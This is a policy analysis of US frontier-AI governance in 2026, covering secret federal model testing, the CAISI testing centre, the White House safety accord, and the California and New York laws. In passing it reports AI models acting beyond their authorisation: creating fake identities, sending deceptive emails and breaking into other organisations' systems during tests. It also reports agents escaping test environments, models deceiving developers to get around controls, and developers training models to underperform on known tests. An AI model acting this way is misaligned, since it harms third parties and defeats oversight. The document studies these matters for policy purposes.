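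Lobbying may have contributed too. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and an advocate of open models, met Lutnick and Trump in the week before the meeting, which Nvidia staff attended, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. No source says that Huang asked for the exclusion, and officials might well have decided on it without him, given the administration's earlier policy.

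Open-weight developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. They avoid a review that could delay a launch, which is useful to a company trying to catch up. But some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government has reviewed. Others did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily, which they could have looked up in a published framework.

No one has reported that outside researchers or allied governments took part in the August discussions. Axios said it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

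### The argument over secrecy

The White House has not publicly explained why it is withholding the framework. Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security or avoiding input from outside experts. The order says that the process for testing cyber capabilities will be classified, but it does not require the government to publish or withhold the rest of the framework.

The security argument for keeping the tests secret is serious. A list of the attacks that worry officials would show a hostile government where American defences are weak. Developers could train a model to do badly on known test questions without removing the underlying skill. Publishing even a numerical threshold might help a developer stop just short of it. If the tests draw on attack methods that intelligence agencies use, publishing the tests would ruin those methods.

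These arguments apply much less to the rest of the framework. An attacker gains very little from knowing which agency runs a review, how long it may take, what makes an organisation eligible as a trusted partner, or whether a company can ask for a second opinion. The government already publishes its guidelines for deciding who gets a security clearance, while keeping the investigation of each applicant confidential. Its public export control lists give technical thresholds for many products with military uses. Publishing a threshold helps people who want to stay under it, but the government has generally accepted that drawback so that companies know what the law requires.

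Secrecy also does little to stop the largest developers from gaming the process, because officials briefed them. Smaller developers, customers, Congress and the public know the least. According to Nolan, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that rules meant to protect the public cannot do so if only the companies have read them.

Critics of the secrecy disagree about how much regulation they want. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, expects a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration produced. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsors a bill on frontier models, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its work. Before the meeting, five Democratic senators reportedly wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models and why it had restricted Anthropic.

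In September more than 25 organisations from the left and the right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led the effort. According to Stan, the coalition argued that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and there was no sign of a release by early December.

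### The testing centre and its legal basis

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government. The Biden administration created it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to let it test their models before and after release. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main government contact for testing. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

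Congress has not established the centre by law. It relies on NIST's general powers to do research and develop voluntary standards, and on the developers' agreements. It cannot demand a model or block a release. It also lacks the usual legal protections of an independent agency, such as a leader with a fixed term whom the president can remove only for a stated cause. A commerce secretary can rename it, reorganise it or change its priorities without asking Congress.

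The centre is also small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed.

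### Reporting to the White House

The Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted anonymity to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

An earlier report supports their account. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said that coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to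 help manage the centre six months earlier. That would have been around April, when the centre lost its new director, although neither report connects the two events.

The officials who spoke to The Information defended the change, while the Associated Press's sources had left government and may have disliked it. Both groups described closer White House control, so that claim is fairly reliable. But neither report says whether White House staff can choose which models the centre tests, see results before the developer does, or change a conclusion.

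Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. It might also make the centre's work more useful, since test results do little good if the officials deciding about a release never read them. The June order had given the centre little part in designing the new tests, despite its experience.

### What independence protects

People outside government cannot repeat most of the centre's tests, because they lack the unreleased models and the classified information. They have to rely on the centre's results, which they can trust only if the centre would also report unwelcome ones. Both the developer and the White House may want a particular result. A president worried about losing a race with China may want a model to pass quickly, while officials in a dispute with a company may want its model to fail.

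CAISI's praise for Anthropic's safeguards, if Anthropic paraphrased it accurately, was awkward for an administration that had restricted the models. Staff who report to the White House would find such a judgement harder to deliver and much harder to publish. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would do this kind of work.

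An administration can influence an evaluator without changing any finding. It can decide which models the evaluator tests, set a deadline too short for difficult tests, or publish only the convenient results. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1975, when it moved the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, out of the Transportation Department because investigators may have to criticise that department.

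The centre was never independent of political officials. Before the White House became involved, it answered to Lutnick, who signed the restrictions on Anthropic and discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman. The new arrangement puts it under different political officials, and may also put its work beyond the reach of freedom of information requests, depending on which White House office receives its reports and where that office keeps them.

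Britain's AI Security Institute has no stronger legal protection than CAISI. No statute establishes it, so a minister could reorganise it much as Lutnick reorganised CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers also want to attract AI investment, and developers give it access voluntarily.

The British institute still publishes. In the summer it reported that two American models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models had created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails, Nolan reported. The institute said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours, and that it had given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards.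 The report embarrassed the institute and both developers, and it gave outsiders enough detail to criticise how the institute had run the tests.

A larger budget makes this easier. It also helps that British ministers have less at stake in a result, since they do not decide whether Anthropic or OpenAI may release a model in the United States. But the institute can test unreleased American models only if their developers provide them. If the US government now decides who counts as a trusted partner, British testers may need its approval as well.

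## The September 2026 safety accord between Trump and AI companies

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page pledge on the safety of frontier models. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision, none of which federal law requires. The pledge was drafted in private, but Trump posted the signed text that night. The testing framework that officials had shown to companies in August is not public.

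### Calls for a slowdown

By September several developers had admitted losing control of their models during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and notes that OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was among the most outspoken of the chief executives who called for AI development to slow down. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns; *Tech CEOs meet Trump as AI slowdown calls intensify* (The News International, 2026) identified it as GPT-6.1 Astra.

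Mark Zuckerberg had distanced Meta from the idea of slowing down AI, according to *Read the deal*, an Associated Press report (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Hours before the accord came out, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI and that the government would not support calls for guardrails.

Trump also had reasons largely unrelated to safety for inviting the executives. Voters in both parties were objecting to new data centres, and the midterm elections were five weeks away. After the lunch, he said the companies had agreed to win communities over by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. Gold (2026) had predicted in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings* that the visiting chief executives were "more likely to be fêted than reprimanded."

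### The self-regulator that stalled

Over the summer, the White House had considered a stronger measure, a draft order to create an industry regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private non-profit that polices American brokers. Firms that trade for the public must by law join it and pay its fees. It writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules and hears appeals. An AI regulator with the same powers could have inspected developers without their consent.

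The order stalled in August. In the week of 17 August Trump telephoned Zuckerberg, who objected to the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). The article relies on Business Insider, which cited a senior White House official. Zuckerberg reportedly argued that the regulator's appointees should share Trump's light-touch approach, but did not ask Trump to drop the regulator. Charles (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg Told Trump How He Felt About Possible AI Regulatory Agency*, describes him simply as opposing the plan. The two accounts may differ little in practice, because a regulator run by people who dislike regulation might do very little.

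The call probably did not stop the order. The plan was reportedly still under consideration on 4 September, more than a week later, and Trump had been wary of regulating AI since at least May. But the call shows that Zuckerberg could argue against a regulator to the president a month before proposing an alternative.

### From a state dinner to a signed text

According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), a Semafor report, Zuckerberg began thinking about a pledge at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, in the week before the lunch. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises the rest of that report and a later one by Politico. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at the dinner, and the idea came out of their conversation. He then discussed principles with Nvidia's Jensen Huang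 and sent round a draft before the lunch. Huang helped win the other guests' support.

Semafor relied on three anonymous sources and Politico on five, though some of them may be the same people. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Outsiders have no earlier draft to compare with the signed version, so they cannot tell what the officials added or removed. They could make that comparison for the executive order in May because a draft had leaked.

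The dinner gave Zuckerberg an opportunity, but everyone else had their own reasons to agree quickly. Trump needed to answer public fears without regulation. The companies all wanted to avoid a regulator with powers like FINRA's, and those whose models had misbehaved needed to reassure customers. Another executive could probably have persuaded Trump to accept a similar pledge. Zuckerberg's access mattered more for the details, because writing the first draft let him set the terms the others had to negotiate.

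### Who signed and who was absent

*Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among 31 guests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 31 guests attended the White House lunch. Trump posted the seating chart, which put Huang on his right and Elon Musk on his left. Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for their companies. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, and Musk signed for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

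Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Both build their own models and sell access to other developers' models, so a large part of the American market is outside the accord. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reported that no European company signed and that nobody asked one to.

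The guests named in news coverage were company leaders and politicians. Trump did not promise to consult groups outside the industry until five days later. By then the companies had settled their commitments, and people who might have asked for public audit reports or independently chosen auditors had lost their best chance.

### What the companies promised

Trump called the accord the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while the signed document is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities." webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which carries a report by the Indian news agency ANI, describes most of the text. Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up "four layers of controls and audits."

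The first layer is a set of internal controls. A company must monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning how far they behave as the developer intends, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It must also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. These duties apply during training as well as after release, which helps fill the gap the government's voluntary framework leaves in the months before release.

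The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems. Internal audit departments at banks and other large companies do similar work.

For the third layer, the company must engage an independent external "auditor or evaluator." These can be quite different jobs. An evaluator might test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, while an auditor might only check that the company followed its own procedures. The accord calls for an assessment of whether the controls are "operating as intended," and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. A company with weak controls could therefore pass, as long as the controls worked as designed.

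The fourth layer is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor and ensures that the company fixes any problems. Independent directors normally don't work for the company or do significant business with it, but they may still depend on the person who chooses them. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

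The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The accord set no dates. The table adds the dates that the signatories agreed with the administration on 3 December.

| Promise | Date agreed in December | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Internal team and external auditor |
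| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 | Board committee |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit | Board committee |
| Independent board committee | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance | Nobody named |
| Regular meetings on standards | None | Nobody named |

A company that breaks one of these promises faces no penalty under the accord. If the auditor finds a fault, the company is supposed to fix it, but no reported clause requires it to stop training a model or delay a release in the meantime, or to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government.

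### What "morally binding" can mean

Trump described the accord as "morally binding" and, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*, "almost like a constitution." Courts can enforce a constitution against government officials, but they would have trouble enforcing the accord even as a contract. A contract normally requires each side to give something in exchange, and the companies do not appear to have received anything specific for signing. The text also gives nobody a right to complain of a breach.

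A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a company that advertised audits it had never carried out would risk such a case. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook (now Meta) of breaking its privacy promises to users, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the resulting order. Investors can also sue over false statements that affect a share price. But these laws punish deception, and a company that openly announced it was leaving the accord would not be deceiving anyone.

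A company that breaks its word risks its reputation. Customers may leave, employees may resign and rival signatories may complain. Newsweek doubted that this was enough. Its commentary, as summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026), argued that morality was perhaps the last word people associate with corporate boardrooms. A signatory may behave better than that, but a breach will hurt its reputation only if outsiders learn of it, which is harder if the audits stay confidential.

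The companies may worry more about displeasing Trump. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models had shown that officials could hurt a developer without a new law. That kind of threat could make companies keep their promises. It would also make enforcement depend on personal relations, since officials might overlook a breach by a company they liked and use a minor one against a company they disliked.

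### The task force and the December dates

Trump said on the day of the lunch that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise." On 4 October he instead announced the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by intelligence director Jay Clayton. The vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and government personnel chief Scott Kupor. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune. Stan points out that the force has no statutory authority and no budget. Its leaders do keep the powers of their own offices, and some of those are considerable.

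Two of the vice chairs have also dealt with these companies in other government roles. Michael was the Pentagon's negotiator in its dispute with Anthropic. Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. METR would be an obvious choice for some of the external evaluations, but a company might hesitate to hire an organisation that one of the accord's overseers is investigating.

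The force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action," but according to the White House, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

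On 3 December the task force met representatives of all six signatories and agreed the dates, which the White House published on X that evening. The commitments remain voluntary, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying that the companies committed to "minimum internal standards" for internal controls, which could mean one minimum for all six or one that each company writes for itself.

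At the same meeting, officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. The assessment may well be right, but the task force gave this reassurance jointly with the companies it was supposed to monitor.

### The arguments for and against

Speed is the accord's clearest advantage. The companies signed it about a week after a dinner conversation, and if they keep to the December dates, each will have an outside auditor three months after signing. Congress had not passed a law on frontier models when they signed. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026). He sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

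The range of signatories also counts in the accord's favour. Amodei wanted AI development to slow down, Zuckerberg did not, and Musk runs a direct competitor to both. A company can more easily accept a safeguard that takes time or money if its rivals accept it too. Amazon and Microsoft weaken this advantage by staying out, because a signatory under pressure could cite either as a reason to relax its own controls.

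Critics object to who wrote the text. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies know their own systems best, and lawmakers often begin with an industry draft, but a formal process lets someone with different interests propose changes and get an answer. A consumer group that read "operating as intended" in a published draft would probably have asked who decides what is intended.

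The September accord copies the auditor and the board committee from financial auditing, where companies also pay their own auditors, but it leaves out the legal protections. Congress strengthened those protections in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the misleading accounts of the energy company Enron. A federally supervised board inspects the auditors of public companies and can fine or bar them. Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. They apply published accounting standards, and investors read their opinions. Without these protections, an AI auditor that wants to be hired again has more reason to be lenient and less to fear if it is.

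Zuckerberg defended the accord to reporters only as "a start," and the signatories accepted in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. Even Amodei said on the day that how to address the risks was "still under discussion." If Congress later makes the audits compulsory, the companies' experience could help it write a workable law. The accord could also make such a law less likely, because opponents of regulation could cite it whenever another model escapes from a test.

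### What early 2027 could reveal

The terms of the companies' contracts with auditors would be more informative than whether they sign them by 31 December, since both supporters and critics expect them to meet that deadline. Supporters would have a stronger case if auditors could examine models still in training, run their own tests and publish at least a summary of their findings. The critics' case would be stronger if auditors only reviewed documents, or if a company hired a firm that already earned large consulting fees from it.

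The companies should have their minimum standards by 31 January. A published standard common to all six would let outsiders compare them and would be a real achievement for direct competitors. If each company instead keeps its own standard confidential, the public will know little more than it did in September. The board meetings are due by the same date, and a committee that delayed a model or reported a serious fault would be strong evidence that the structure can restrain a company. If no committee does either, that would show much less, because there may have been nothing to find.

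The best test of the accord would be a missed deadline or another incident. If a company delayed telling the government about an escaped model, the task force would have to decide whether to act on its October warning. A public explanation and similar treatment of all six companies would suggest that the accord has some force of its own. If officials handled the matter by telephone, or were harder on Anthropic than on Meta for the same failure, critics would have good reason to think that enforcement depends on a company's relations with the White House. The task force's 120 days end about two weeks after the January deadlines, and it could then recommend making the audits compulsory, as the accord allows.

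## Governors and the frontier AI laws of California and New York

Companies can withdraw from the September accord, but California and New York have made some similar duties compulsory. Their legislatures passed three bills on frontier models in 2024 and 2025, and each went to a governor whom companies, investors and campaigners could also approach privately. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder bill, SB 53, a year later. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after lawmakers had agreed to replace most of it. Both chambers had already approved each bill in public, so outsiders can see what the governor rejected or changed.

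### What a governor can do with a passed bill

The governors of California and New York can sign or veto bills. In both states, the legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but it rarely does. A California governor returns a vetoed bill with written objections, and the State Assembly prints such messages in its public journal. The governor does not have to say who argued for the veto.

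New York governors can also sign a bill on condition that legislative leaders pass agreed changes to it, called chapter amendments, the following year. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes that this in effect lets Hochul ask for amendments after the legislature has voted. She had plenty of time to do so, because lawmakers passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025 but did not deliver it to her until 9 December, according to Plural's *S 6953*, a legislative tracking page.

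The governor and lawmakers negotiate chapter amendments in private and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, do not publish the details. But the legislature must still pass the agreed changes as an ordinary bill. If it does not, the original law stands.

### California's veto and its second attempt

SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that they would also have needed to be able to switch off models they controlled. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the developers. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported that the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

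Much of the lobbying of Newsom was open. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked him in a public letter to veto the bill, while Anthropic wrote to him that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. What company leaders and investors told him in private is much less well documented.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous. He wrote that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security." He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

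The California Chamber of Commerce thanked Governor Gavin Newsom for vetoing SB 1047, saying in a statement that the bill would have stifled innovation. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, said in his own statement that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from US policymakers, and that voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public."

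Newsom later signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. This casts some doubt on his objection to regulating by size, and suggests that the strictness of SB 1047 probably mattered more to him than its threshold. Industry opponents had complained about that strictness, but his veto message also mentioned the risk of curtailing innovation, so it does not show that they persuaded him. Outsiders can make this comparison only because he had to put his reasons in writing.

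On the day of the veto, Newsom asked a group of academic experts to advise the state. The group's final report, published in June 2025, set out a blueprint for regulating frontier models without endorsing any bill, according to PYMNTS. By then, Wiener was working on SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and publish basic information about each new frontier model. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

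The legislature made the late changes to SB 53 before the bill reached Newsom. The San Francisco Public Press reported that, after industry lobbyists complained about early drafts, amendments reduced the fines, narrowed the whistleblower protections, relaxed incident reporting and removed compulsory outside audits. Wiener did not respond to the outlet's request for documents about his contacts with the industry, and legislative officials refused to release any, citing an exemption for lawmakers' correspondence. The public can see how legislators voted on SB 53 but not who asked for these cuts.

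One documented request to Newsom came in August 2025, when OpenAI's top lobbyist asked him to let companies meet state requirements by following federal or international ones (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). New York's final law, which borrows heavily from SB 53, contains a much narrower version. The state may accept incident reports made under federal rules, but only if those rules are at least roughly as strict.

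### What New York's legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, was stricter. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm." Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The model had to contribute to the harm either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

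Several industry associations had objected to the bill while lawmakers were still working on it. In a May 2025 letter published by the R Street Institute (2025), they argued that developers could not foresee every way other people might misuse their models. They also opposed fines linked to a company's spending on computing. The version that passed in June set fixed maximum fines instead.

After the vote, NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs, pressed Hochul to reject the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The network spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements and sent New Yorkers text messages opposing the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) found that Alphabet and Meta also concentrated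 their state lobbying money on bills like this one.

Both sides also raised money for Hochul's re-election while she was deciding. Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect, reported that fundraisers for her had been held by the industry association Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed the bill for months. In October Alex Bores, the Assembly member who co-wrote the bill, co-hosted a dinner that raised nearly $250,000, according to a New York Times report cited by the San Francisco Public Press. Neither account covers what the hosts asked of her.

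### The governor's rewrite

In December, Hochul's office responded to the bill with a draft that replaced its entire text with California's, almost word for word. Bloomberg Government's *NY’s Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that the draft would remove key provisions the industry opposed. Tech:NYC had told The New York Times that it wanted the RAISE Act to look more like California's law, as the draft did. But sources quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said the draft went further than Tech:NYC wanted, and that the association had preferred some of the bill's original wording.

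City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists several changes that lawmakers won after at first refusing the draft. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, including any they reasonably believed had happened. They would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, while the draft had required them only to describe how they "approach" them. A new state office would oversee the law. The final text also allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, whereas Dayen reported that Hochul's draft capped fines at $1 million for any violation.

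Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, and its sponsors introduced the agreed replacement on 8 January 2026. She signed the replacement on 27 March, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The original, which was stricter, was due to take effect on 19 March, so it was nominally in force for about a week.

The table compares the bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 with the replacement, published by the New York State Senate (2026).

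| Provision | As passed, June 2025 | Final text, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million, plus some smaller models trained from them | Trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| Developers with the main duties | Spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models | Annual revenue above $500 million |
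| Safety plan | Publish a safety protocol; give the state a nearly complete copy on request | Publish a framework and comply with it |
| Release of a model | Banned if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban; publish a report on the model and its assessed risks |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including for some events that only show increased risk | Within 72 hours, but mostly for events that have caused harm; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
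| Models used inside the company | Ban also covers use by the developer, except for development and testing | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state, normally every three months |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement, including their main owners, and pay for the oversight |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
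| Start date | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

Switching from computing costs to revenue could exempt a well-funded company that has trained a powerful model but sold very little. The final text is stricter in some other ways. It counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, half the earlier number. The new office can also write further reporting rules without the legislature's approval.

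The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the smaller fines. The bill as passed required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights, or a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm. The final text requires reporting a theft or loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that companies need to report only after harm has occurred, which is nearly right but omits the rule on deception.

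The change could affect incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring anyone. The original bill would probably have required a report, because the agents were acting on their own and showed they could carry out a cyberattack. Under the final wording, which matches California's on this point, the duty to report would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about.

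### OpenAI's campaign in the states

Lehane calls OpenAI's plan "reverse federalism." He told Politico (*The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*) that the company wanted large states to copy one another's laws and "de facto create a national standard" while Congress was deadlocked. He counted California and New York as successes and named Illinois as the next target.

In Illinois, OpenAI endorsed a bill that required outside audits, a requirement that lawmakers had removed from SB 53. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws and has criticised OpenAI, was pleasantly surprised. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy* reported that Anthropic backed a competing bill. OpenAI's campaign is therefore not simply an attempt to get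 the weakest possible rules. A company that already meets California's requirements gains from having the same ones elsewhere, and audits may burden it less than they burden smaller rivals.

This campaign appeared to conflict with federal policy, because President Trump had ordered agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. In May 2026 Semafor reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the White House had nevertheless given OpenAI a "green light" to pursue state laws. No other outlet appears to have confirmed this independently. Such approval would have been a change of approach, since the White House had recently fought a Republican state legislator's bill on frontier developers that capped penalties at $1 million, according to The Next Web (2026).

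OpenAI did not need permission to lobby a state legislature, but a private assurance would have been valuable if it meant that federal lawyers would not challenge the resulting laws, or that officials would not hold the campaign against the company. Other developers and the states could not have relied on an assurance they had never seen. It is unclear from Semafor's short account whether officials gave such an assurance or simply told OpenAI that they did not object to modest transparency laws.

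### Did access weaken the laws?

Public pressure does not explain the rewrite of the RAISE Act. The San Francisco Public Press cites polling in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported the bill, and found that 73 of the 79 letters to legislators favoured it. Hochul still insisted on the California text, and Andrew Gounardes, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, said that lawmakers had failed to persuade her office otherwise. Her draft gave Tech:NYC the alignment with California it had asked for, while the group was helping her raise money.

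Access alone cannot account for Hochul's choice, because the bill's supporters had also raised money for her, and there are other explanations. Opponents were openly threatening legislators. Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million in pledges from technology investors and executives, was attacking Bores during his campaign for Congress, and any politician could see that supporting the bill might hurt them politically. Hochul also had a respectable policy reason to copy California. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that the RAISE Act avoided adding to a patchwork of state laws because it matched existing rules. However, matching rules could also make New York's law redundant, and one of Transformer's sources saw little difference between signing Hochul's draft and vetoing the bill.

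Hochul's options were limited because lawmakers had already passed a bill. She could not put her own draft into law, and without a deal she would have had to sign the stricter bill or veto it. According to Transformer, insiders thought a veto was unlikely once California had enacted SB 53. Lawmakers used this leverage to restore the 72-hour deadline and add an oversight office that their own bill had not included. Bores said the outcome proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety."

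California's legislature had much less protection in 2024, when no state had yet regulated frontier models and Newsom could reject SB 1047 outright by promising to find a better approach. This suggests that New York's lawmakers owed their bargaining power partly to SB 53, not just to having passed a bill. They still could not keep the ban on releasing dangerous models, the only provision that could have stopped a launch.

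Access seems to have had less room to change the outcome in New York than in Washington in May, when Trump could stop an order on the morning he was due to sign it. Readers can measure the weakening by comparing the two New York texts, but the evidence does not show how much of it came from private conversations rather than advertising, campaign money or Hochul's own judgement.

### What is in force in December 2026

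SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and an Illinois law is also due to start in 2027. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that Hochul announced the first full-time employee of New York's oversight office only in September. The office opened registration for large developers in November, and Attorney General Letitia James set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act the same month, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

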